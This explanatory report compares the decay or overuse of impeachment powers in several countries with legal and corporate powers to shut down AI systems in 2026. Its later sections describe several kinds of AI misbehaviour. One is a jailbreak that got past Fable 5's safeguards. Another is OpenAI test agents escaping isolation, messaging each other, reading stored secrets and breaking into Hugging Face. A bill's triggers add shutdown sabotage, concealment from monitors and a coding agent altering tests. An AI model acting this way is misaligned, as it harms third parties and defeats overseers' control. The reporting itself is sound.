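Kalt thinks impeachment had the opposite effect on Donald Trump, who never came close to conviction, had no need to make concessions, and was "emboldened". Two days after his first acquittal, in February 2020, Trump dismissed two officials who had testified against him. The game predicts that a president with a secure shield will act this way, though Trump might have dismissed them anyway.

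Trump had given way earlier in the same affair, when he released withheld military aid to Ukraine in September 2019, two days after House committees announced an investigation. Removal was no more likely then than it was later. Exposure seems to have changed his conduct when the prospect of a Senate trial did not, so some of the restraint people credit to impeachment may come from investigation.

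### How a power wastes away

A threat that always deters is never carried out, and long disuse can make it less credible. "The Atrophy of Constitutional Powers" (Adrian Vermeule, 2012) is about this kind of decay. Richard Albert calls its end point constitutional desuetude. His *Los métodos de la reforma informal* defines this as a written constitutional rule no longer binding politicians because they have knowingly left it unused for a long time and publicly disowned it. The text stays the same. Canada's constitution, for example, still lets the federal government disallow provincial laws, a power last used in 1943.

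Desuetude requires people to believe that using the power would be wrong, so disuse alone is not enough. The title of Albert's *Constitutional Disuse or Desuetude* (2014) also distinguishes the two. A fire extinguisher that nobody has needed is unused, but everyone still expects to use it in a fire.

Vermeule's *Conventions in Court* helps explain how they come to believe this. He uses "convention" to mean an unwritten rule that politicians regularly follow because they feel obliged to, whether from principle or from fear of blame, retaliation or losing an election. After George Washington stepped down after his second term, it became a convention that presidents served no more than two, until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940. If legislators go long enough without removing a president, leaving presidents in office can become a convention too, and those who try to remove one will look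 like the rule-breakers.

The next attempt is then harder. Its supporters have to defend the power itself as well as the charges, and because nobody has experience of the procedure, the accused can dispute every step. Even raising the subject can damage those who do it. *Be Careful What You Wish for* (Healy, 2022) describes how American politicians and journalists began calling impeachment the "I-word" in the late 1980s, because anyone who discussed it seriously risked seeming reckless or disloyal. A first declaration of incapacity under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment would face all of these problems.

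In the threat game, suppose that a legislature's payoff from removing an abusive president starts at 7 and falls by 1 with each decade of disuse. After 30 years the payoff is 4, the same as for toleration, and soon afterwards the threat is empty. The presidents' good behaviour caused this decay by giving the legislature no occasion to act. Presidents cannot tell exactly when the threat lapsed, so they may keep behaving well for some time afterwards.

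American judges don't generally treat an unused power as legally lost. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has rejected a "use it or lose it" view of government power, according to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. But a removal power also depends on legislators' willingness to vote for removal, which courts can't create.

### Why Britain stopped impeaching

British impeachment seems to have simply decayed. The Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, in 1787. The trial lasted seven years, the public grew tired of it, and the Lords acquitted him. They also acquitted Viscount Melville, a former head of the navy, in 1806, and nobody has faced an impeachment trial since. The Conversation's *Why the British abandoned impeachment* treats these two failures as ending the procedure's usefulness. A parliamentary committee said in 1999 that it "may be considered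 obsolete", according to the University of Warwick, and UK Parliament's glossary entry *Impeachment* says the same.

However, Parliament had already revived impeachment after a longer gap. It tried nobody by impeachment for some 160 years, from the mid-fifteenth century until 1621, and then used the power against the ministers of James I. This suggests that disuse alone does not end the power.

The difference was that Parliament later had another way to remove ministers. PSA Parliaments' *What ever happened to impeachment in the United Kingdom* (2022) dates the change to the 1740s, when Robert Walpole resigned after realising he had lost the confidence of the Commons. Under what became known as ministerial responsibility, ministers answer to the Commons for their conduct, and a government that loses the Commons' support must go. Melville's case shows how little impeachment added. The Commons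 censured him in April 1805 on the Speaker's casting vote, after a 216–216 tie, and he was out of office well before the Lords tried him.

When MPs tried to impeach Tony Blair in 2004 over the invasion of Iraq, their motion reached the order paper but went no further. Blair had a large majority, so it would probably have failed even if impeachment had been in regular use. In *Reimagining impeachment*, Monaghan (2022) argues that under the system that replaced impeachment, MPs in the governing party can bring down a prime minister only by risking their own seats, so a government with a comfortable majority is hard to hold to account.

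Monaghan wants a new impeachment law focused on breaches of constitutional norms. Twelve MPs could start a case, a panel of experts would examine it, and a special court of seven judges and seven lay members would decide it after a Commons vote. The court could ban someone from public office but not imprison them. He expects the power to be used rarely and to work mainly as a deterrent. Ministers would be protected while their party controlled the Commons, but the law would still apply to them afterwards, so those who expect the other party to win eventually would have reason to fear it.

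His model is Denmark, whose impeachment court convicted a former justice minister in 1995 for illegally keeping Tamil refugees' families out of the country. The court had last heard a case in 1910. It convicted another former minister in 2021. The long gap before 1995 evidently did not stop the court from working, perhaps because the constitution sets out who sits on it and nobody had declared the court obsolete.

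More recently, the British Parliament has also revived the "humble address", a motion that can require the government to hand over documents. *How Parliament rediscovered the power of the humble address* (Lisvane, 2026) explains that these motions became scarce because governments began routinely publishing most of the information they sought. In the parliament of 2017 to 2019, when the government had no majority of its own, the opposition proposed ten and the Commons passed four. The Commons later found ministers in contempt for withholding legal advice on Brexit. In February 2026, another address obtained about 1,000 pages on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington.

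This power was easy to revive because it needs one majority vote and some parliamentary time, and it is used to obtain papers, not to remove someone from office. Lisvane adds that the government was a willing participant in the Mandelson case.

### Peru, where removal became routine

Peru has the opposite problem. Its constitution lets Congress declare the presidency vacant for "permanent moral incapacity" but does not define the phrase. The Constitutional Tribunal declined to define it in November 2020. Congress used the clause against Alberto Fujimori in 2000 and then did not use it again for 17 years.

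| Date of vote | President | Result (87 of 130 votes needed) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Pedro Pablo Kuczynski | Fewer than ten votes short; he resigned in March 2018, before a second vote |
| September 2020 | Martín Vizcarra | 32 votes; survived |
| November 2020 | Martín Vizcarra | 105 votes; removed |
| March 2022 | Pedro Castillo | 55 votes; survived |
| December 2022 | Pedro Castillo | 101 votes; removed |
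| October 2025 | Dina Boluarte | More than 120 votes; removed |

The table leaves out several motions that Congress refused to debate. It also leaves out the February 2026 censure that removed José Jerí, which required only a simple majority. Peru had seven presidents between July 2016 and that vote, and only one, the interim president Francisco Sagasti, left on schedule.

Kuczynski's resignation shows that presidents took this threat seriously, but the threat has not obviously made them behave better. Deterrence depends on how much more likely removal becomes when a president abuses power, not just on how likely removal is. If a president who behaves still has a 50% chance of losing office, behaving is worth only 3 units in the threat game instead of 6. Abuse is then the worse choice only if it carries a removal risk above 70%, rather than above 40%.

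In Peru, a president's survival has depended heavily on deals with parties in Congress. Boluarte survived a scandal over undeclared luxury watches while those parties found her useful. The threat of removal can even provoke abuse of power. Castillo tried to dissolve Congress and rule by decree on the day of the vote that removed him. Some lawmakers who might have kept him in office then voted to remove him.

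### Whether one attempt leads to another

Removal attempts tend to cluster on the same presidents and in the same few countries. A first attempt may make others more likely, because legislators learn the procedure, find out how many more votes they need and find the next attempt less shocking. Votes to remove Vizcarra rose from 32 to 105 in less than two months, although new bribery allegations in between probably mattered more than experience from the first attempt.

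Clustering does not prove that one attempt causes the next. A president with few allies and a serious scandal will face several removal attempts even if none affects the others. Gretchen Helmke's *Institutions on the Edge* (2017) traces repeated crises in Latin America largely to constitutions that give presidents great power, which makes the office more worth fighting over when opponents control Congress. That would produce clusters in the same countries even if earlier attempts did not make later ones more likely.

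Retaliation is a more direct link. Lee Drutman, a political scientist at New America, told Medill News Service that many Republicans thought Democrats had impeached Trump unfairly and wanted to respond in kind. He calls this pattern of retaliation a "doom loop". In December 2023, the House formally opened an impeachment inquiry into Joe Biden. In February 2024, it impeached his homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, by 214 votes to 213, a week after a first attempt failed. The Senate dismissed the charges that April without a full trial.

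### Impeachment as a gesture

*Indispensable Remedy* (Healy, 2018) reports that before Trump, House members had drawn up articles of impeachment against only 11 of 44 presidents. In Trump's first year alone, they introduced four resolutions containing nine articles. Representative Al Green has since forced repeated votes on impeaching Trump. None of these efforts had a realistic prospect of conviction.

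Kalt says that for about 200 years the House would not pursue an impeachment without a good chance of conviction. He calls the period since 1998 the "Age of Futile Impeachments". He says members can demand a president's removal knowing that nothing will come of it, and he compares them to a dog that barks at a squirrel from behind a closed door.

The public also learns less from each accusation when accusations are frequent. Suppose one president in ten has done something grave enough to justify removal. If members propose impeachment in 80% of the grave cases and 5% of the others, a voter who hears of a proposal can infer a 64% chance that the case is grave. If members propose it in every grave case and 60% of the others, that chance falls to 16%. Voters would then be right to pay less attention to proposals, even though members had missed no grave cases.

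The record does not show that repeated impeachments have made senators less willing to convict. Seven Republicans voted to convict Trump in 2021, compared with one a year earlier. The second charge was more serious, so the two votes are not directly comparable, but a strong case could evidently still persuade some senators after a weaker one had failed.

### Whether removal should be more common

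Healy, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, has long argued that the United States impeaches too few presidents. The presidency has become far more powerful since 1787, yet the official who can do the most harm has better job security than almost any other American. Healy thinks the usual fears about impeachment are exaggerated. Congress passed major laws during Watergate, the stock market boomed during Bill Clinton's impeachment, and removing him would only have put his elected running mate in charge. Healy quotes Elbridge Gerry, who told the Constitutional Convention that a bad magistrate "ought to be kept in fear" of impeachments.

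After Trump's two acquittals, Healy still thought impeachment was safe but was less hopeful that it could discipline a president. This concession is significant because Gerry's argument depends on presidents fearing impeachment, and those who are sure of acquittal have little to fear.

Some scholars who compare countries would use removal even more widely. They would remove a president who has lost almost all support and can no longer govern, even without proof of a crime, and then hold a new election. They point out that past removals have not generally damaged democracy. Peru is a difficult case for them, because a Congress that can remove any unpopular president may have little reason to help one govern.

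Posner and Vermeule argue for more confrontation on different grounds. When two branches fight over their powers and one gives way, the result guides everyone who comes later. But the politicians involved bear the burden of the fight and get only a small part of that benefit, so they tend to avoid fights that would be worth having. Posner and Vermeule suspect the United States has too few of these showdowns, though they accept that some are needless and others settle a question too early or wrongly.

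Drutman and others who want to keep impeachment as a last resort worry that people stop taking it seriously when it happens regularly. This warning conflicts less with Healy's proposal than it seems to, because Healy wants presidents to face a real risk of removal and Drutman is complaining about impeachments that carry no such risk. If the House impeached twice as many presidents and the Senate acquitted them all, the next president would have no more reason to fear removal than the last. A single conviction for a grave abuse would probably do more to deter later presidents, even if the Senate did not convict another for a century.

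## Who has the authority to shut down an AI system

The main legal powers to stop an AI system took effect or were first used in 2026, and several more are still proposals. They raise the same questions as impeachment: who can start the process, who else must agree, what they have to show, how long it takes, who bears the cost and how it ends.

### Ability, authority and duty

Being able to shut down an AI system is different from having the authority to do so, and neither creates a duty to act. The soldiers who flew President Zelaya out of Honduras in 2009 were able to remove him but had no authority to do so. The US Senate has the authority to remove a president but no duty to use it. British election officials have a duty to open a recall petition once a court or Parliament has triggered one.

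The ability to shut down an AI system means having working technical controls that can cut off a model's users or stop inference, the process by which it produces output. A person has the authority to order this if a law or a company's rules allow it, and a duty if the rules also specify when they must.

Any of these can be missing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, points out in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees the leading companies can shut a system down. A shutdown order would achieve nothing if the company lacked the controls to carry it out. The US government has also sought early access to powerful models without gaining any power to stop them. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to let the government test their models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before general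 release, but taking part is voluntary, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

### Withdrawal from the European market

The European Commission has the clearest power now in force. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it may request that the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Elsewhere in the Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a product from new customers, and "recall" means taking it back from existing customers or disabling it.

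The Commission can fine a provider that refuses its request. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A case would normally begin with an evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to examine it. The office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

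The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, meaning harm on a scale that matters to the whole EU. Read literally, the European Commission's *Article 93* sets a looser test for the harsher measures of restriction, withdrawal and recall, which only have to be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so in practice withdrawal would probably be a last resort.

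The Act also gives providers procedural rights borrowed from an older product safety regulation, according to its recital (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, though it can skip the wait in an emergency.

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, a year after providers' obligations began, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* notes that models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has since changed other parts of the Act, but the official consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to Article 93.

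The power covers only the European market. A provider could withdraw a model from the EU and keep running it everywhere else.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department has found that it can come close to switching off an AI system by using export control law, though Congress did not write the law for that purpose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require a licence before sensitive technology goes abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company through a private notice called an "is-informed" letter, and it has done so fairly regularly for semiconductors bound for China, according to Just Security.

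On 12 June 2026, Commerce sent such a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to the company's Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It relied on a provision about emerging technologies essential to national security and on a section of the export regulations, according to Cyber Security News.

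Formally, this power covers who may use a model, not whether it runs. But a company that can't check its users' nationality has to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did.

The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement without anyone else's agreement. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce doesn't have to publish its reasons, and the 2018 Act exempts its decisions from most of the court review that other federal agencies face. The requirement lasts until Commerce grants a licence or lifts the requirement, as it did on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

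No such control applies to those models now. The power still exists, but its legal basis is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented and questions whether that law lets the government dictate who can use an AI system. Members of the House raised similar concerns in a letter to the Commerce Department, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Commerce withdrew its order after 18 days, which left the question open.

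### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down. It would also authorize the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a company to use those means. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

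The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, by contrast, the vice president can't act without a majority of the cabinet.

Before giving an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
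- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires harm. The last is very broad, because AI systems often pursue unintended goals in small ways, such as when a coding agent alters a test instead of fixing the program. The bill limits this by requiring the order to be proportionate, so a minor incident might justify no more than suspending one account.

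The bill's sponsors describe the trigger a little differently. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a press release, refers to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill requires that an incident has already happened, but the incident can be far less than catastrophic.

An order would apply even while the company appealed. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The process would be slower before an order was issued, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The emergency power might go unused for two weeks because the Secretary had not heard about the incident.

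Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that earned $500 million a year would lose a year's earnings in 25 days. For a company that earned $30 billion a year, the maximum European fine of 3% would be $900 million. The American penalty would reach that amount after 45 days.

The bill sets no expiry date for a shutdown order and no procedure for lifting one, apart from the appeals. It does require the company to preserve the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, so the shutdown would be reversible. That makes a shutdown closer to suspending a president than to removing one. Officials writing the detailed rules would also have to consider having companies move essential operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which is the bill's closest equivalent to a line of succession.

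The bill might not have covered the incident that drew attention to it. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The bill covers technology that a company offers to outsiders and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year, and it excludes structured testing. Homeland Security could argue that a test ends when the model escapes, and it could widen the definitions by rule.

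Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, calls it a catch that the Trump administration would decide when to use the shutdown power. The same worry would apply to any administration with a grudge against a particular company.

The bill is not law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

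### Going to court before or after

Senate negotiators have been drafting a power to block a model's release, which would come earlier than a shutdown. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned about it in September. The government could block only the most advanced models, if it judged them unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was leading the talks with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

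Anthropic has proposed something narrower. After the June letter, it argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company then circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic has promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

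On the reported terms, the Senate's draft would make the company go to court to get a model released, while Anthropic's would make the government go to court to stop one. This decides what happens to the model while everyone waits. Suppose that a wrongful block costs $50 million a day, that a dangerous model does an expected $1 billion of damage a day, and that p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Blocking first and arguing later is then better when

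p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 50

which is true whenever p is above about 4.8%. If a dangerous model would do only $50 million of damage a day, p would have to be above 50%. The length of the court case cancels out, though a longer case makes either mistake more expensive.

For catastrophic risks, this favours letting the government act first, as long as officials judge p honestly. If they might exaggerate it to punish a company they dislike, getting a judge's approval first is worth some delay. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, which would narrow the difference between the two approaches.

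### Inside the companies

Before a model is released, the company that built it holds most of the authority to stop it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that many companies have published safety policies that commit them to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Companies write these policies themselves and can change them.

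OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability to have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" to have them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group, which specialises in the risks, recommends safeguards but can't stop a release on its own authority. The company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, it said it would revise the framework.

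OpenAI has become much better able to stop its research models. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the system checks a job's permission each time the job needs more output from a model, and refuses if someone has marked the job for termination. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, all requests fail until it is working again. Researchers can't leave the stop function out of their programs, because it is part of the shared infrastructure that runs the models. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model down.

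The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to decide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes something close to a duty governing that decision. When monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The software can also pause some jobs without waiting for a person.

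Under OpenAI's rule, the job stops unless somebody clears it. This reverses the usual burden in a removal, where accusers must make their case before a president leaves office. But the rule's phrase "expected to" is an instruction to employees, and no outsider can enforce it.

OpenAI has also built in points at which a model needs permission to continue. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, a model must pass a safety review before each move, and weak evidence can lead the company to halt training or withhold a release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would extend this to training itself by requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).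 OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration for now. If it adopts them, a training run will be more like a fixed term of office, which ends unless somebody renews it.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored, and says that tighter security has delayed its research.

The board has authority over the executives. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that in 2024 OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay model launches. A board can also remove the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", as TechYes recounts. He returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. But dismissing an executive doesn't stop any AI system, and a successor may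 make the same decisions.

### The powers compared

| Power and status | Who can start | Who else must agree | What they must show | Speed | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Nobody | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed deadline | Binding commitments, or the Commission or a court lifts it |
| US export controls (in force, June letter withdrawn) | Commerce Department | Nobody | A national security risk, not necessarily in public | At once | Commerce grants a licence or withdraws the requirement |
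| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary | Nobody, after consulting two officials | That a covered incident has occurred | At once, even during an appeal | The Secretary or an appeals court lifts it |
| Senate draft (no text published) | Federal government | Not settled | That the model is unsafe | Before release | A successful challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | Federal government | A court | An imminent catastrophic risk | After the court rules | Not reported |
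| OpenAI's research controls (in use) | Monitoring software or staff | Nobody | An alarm that staff can't rule out in 30 minutes | 35 seconds from the decision | OpenAI lets the job resume |

Four of the six need the agreement of only one institution, whereas impeachment usually needs two. Whichever of the six is used, the developer generally loses revenue or research time, and customers lose a service they may depend on. Neither Article 93 nor the Kill Switch bill offers compensation for a mistaken order.

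The European power, the export controls and the Kill Switch bill are also discretionary. The Commission "may" request a withdrawal, Commerce may send a letter and the Secretary "may" order a shutdown, but none of them has to, however strong the evidence. OpenAI's internal rule, by contrast, includes a deadline for acting.

### What no authority reaches

All of these powers work through a company that controls the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. The developer can take down the download page, but it can't retrieve or disable copies already downloaded. A European recall of such a model would bind the provider but wouldn't stop those copies from running. American export rules generally don't apply to technology that is already public.

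The Kill Switch bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar connection, so it would not cover a developer that only published weights. It might cover a large cloud company that hosted the same model for customers, if the company earned enough from it. Shutting down that service would inconvenience many users, but a determined user could move to another host or run the model on a private machine.

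In August, American officials and AI executives were considering whether to restrict Chinese models with published weights, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to the article from Lieu's office. Officials could forbid American companies to use or host these models, but they have no authority over a developer in Beijing and cannot delete copies people have already downloaded. Stolen weights pose the same problem, and nobody may know who has them.

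Unreleased models are a less obvious gap in government authority. Article 93 covers what a provider supplies to the market, and the Kill Switch bill covers services for outsiders. The Commerce Department could stop a laboratory's foreign employees from using a model, which might slow the work but would not end it. If a research model misbehaves during training, only employees of the company training it have clear authority to stop it.

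## What happened when AI systems could have been stopped

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic take its newest AI models offline three days after their release. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and no government is known to have considered ordering OpenAI to stop anything. OpenAI halted those tests itself and later paused parts of its training twice. It had also reversed two decisions, in 2023 and 2025, after protests from staff and from users.

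### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are built on the same underlying model, which was better than any other at the time at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards to block requests that might help an attacker. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

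On Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that they did not describe. These informal requests failed, and the deadline passed with the models still available. The Commerce Department then sent a legal order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable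 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably tell who they were and disabled both models for everyone.

### Whether the order was justified

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave no reason in the letter. He cited export control laws and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Over the weekend, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that it had never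 refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be true, since a company can refuse to withdraw a model and still be willing to fix it.

The best argument for acting the same day would be that someone hostile was already using the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that the government suspected a China-linked group of doing so. But that report relied on unnamed sources and didn't explain the suspicion, and Anthropic says officials never raised it with the company.

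Anthropic argued that the order was disproportionate. It said that the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws without one, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop new releases across the industry. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

Administration officials had told Fox Business that the jailbreak gave access to the underlying model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's tests count against that, though the company was not a neutral judge. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders normally ask. On the evidence now public, the jailbreak did not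 justify shutting down the models, but officials had to decide on the Friday, before most of this testing had been done.

Others worried about the precedent. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that all software has flaws that need patching and asked whether the government could now switch off an American AI company's product whenever someone reported one. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that companies might become less open with the government, a serious risk for any shutdown power that relies on them to report problems. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order came from hostility to Anthropic or from extreme caution about national security. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on the military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection.

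The order had little public support outside the administration. A technology policy expert in Washington, also unnamed, told Fox Business that a company leading the debate on AI safety should expect a tough response if it seems reluctant to deal with a safety problem. This helps explain the government's reaction, but it is weaker as a justification.

### How access returned

The order applied "until further notice", with no published test for lifting it. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same abilities, and who in the administration would decide when access could return.

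Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. He let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

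In exchange, Anthropic agreed to watch for and fix security risks, alert the government to malicious activity and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and computing power to test them. A new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it interrupts harmless coding work more often.

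These safeguards were the official reason for lifting the order. Industry criticism and fear of losing ground to foreign rivals may have mattered too, but no official has confirmed it.

Nobody has published an estimate of the harm the shutdown caused. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and a British MP, Al Carns, said hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also covered cyber defenders in allied countries. An order meant to prevent cyberattacks therefore took a defensive tool away from America's partners. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argues that the ban also damaged the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad. Politicians in France and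 Britain soon called for systems that Washington could not shut off.

The order probably also affected other companies. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model only to government-approved users, Semafor reported. This was a request, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused one. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios.

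### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could hack by giving them very hard problems with some of their safeguards reduced. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. They reached the internet anyway and got into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers. An unreleased research model did most of this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

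OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier. The dates below come from the company's account and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | The news did not reach the managers who later led the security response |
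| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which on-call staff traced to the messages | Decided that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The agents' heavy activity had knocked out an internal service the day before | Closed some security gaps, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 19 July | A security alert showed unusual use of login credentials | Began stopping the tests |

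The agents broke into Hugging Face between the third and fourth of these dates, so the decision on 27 June not to stop came about two weeks before the worst of the damage. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted them, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

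The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. The company later deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

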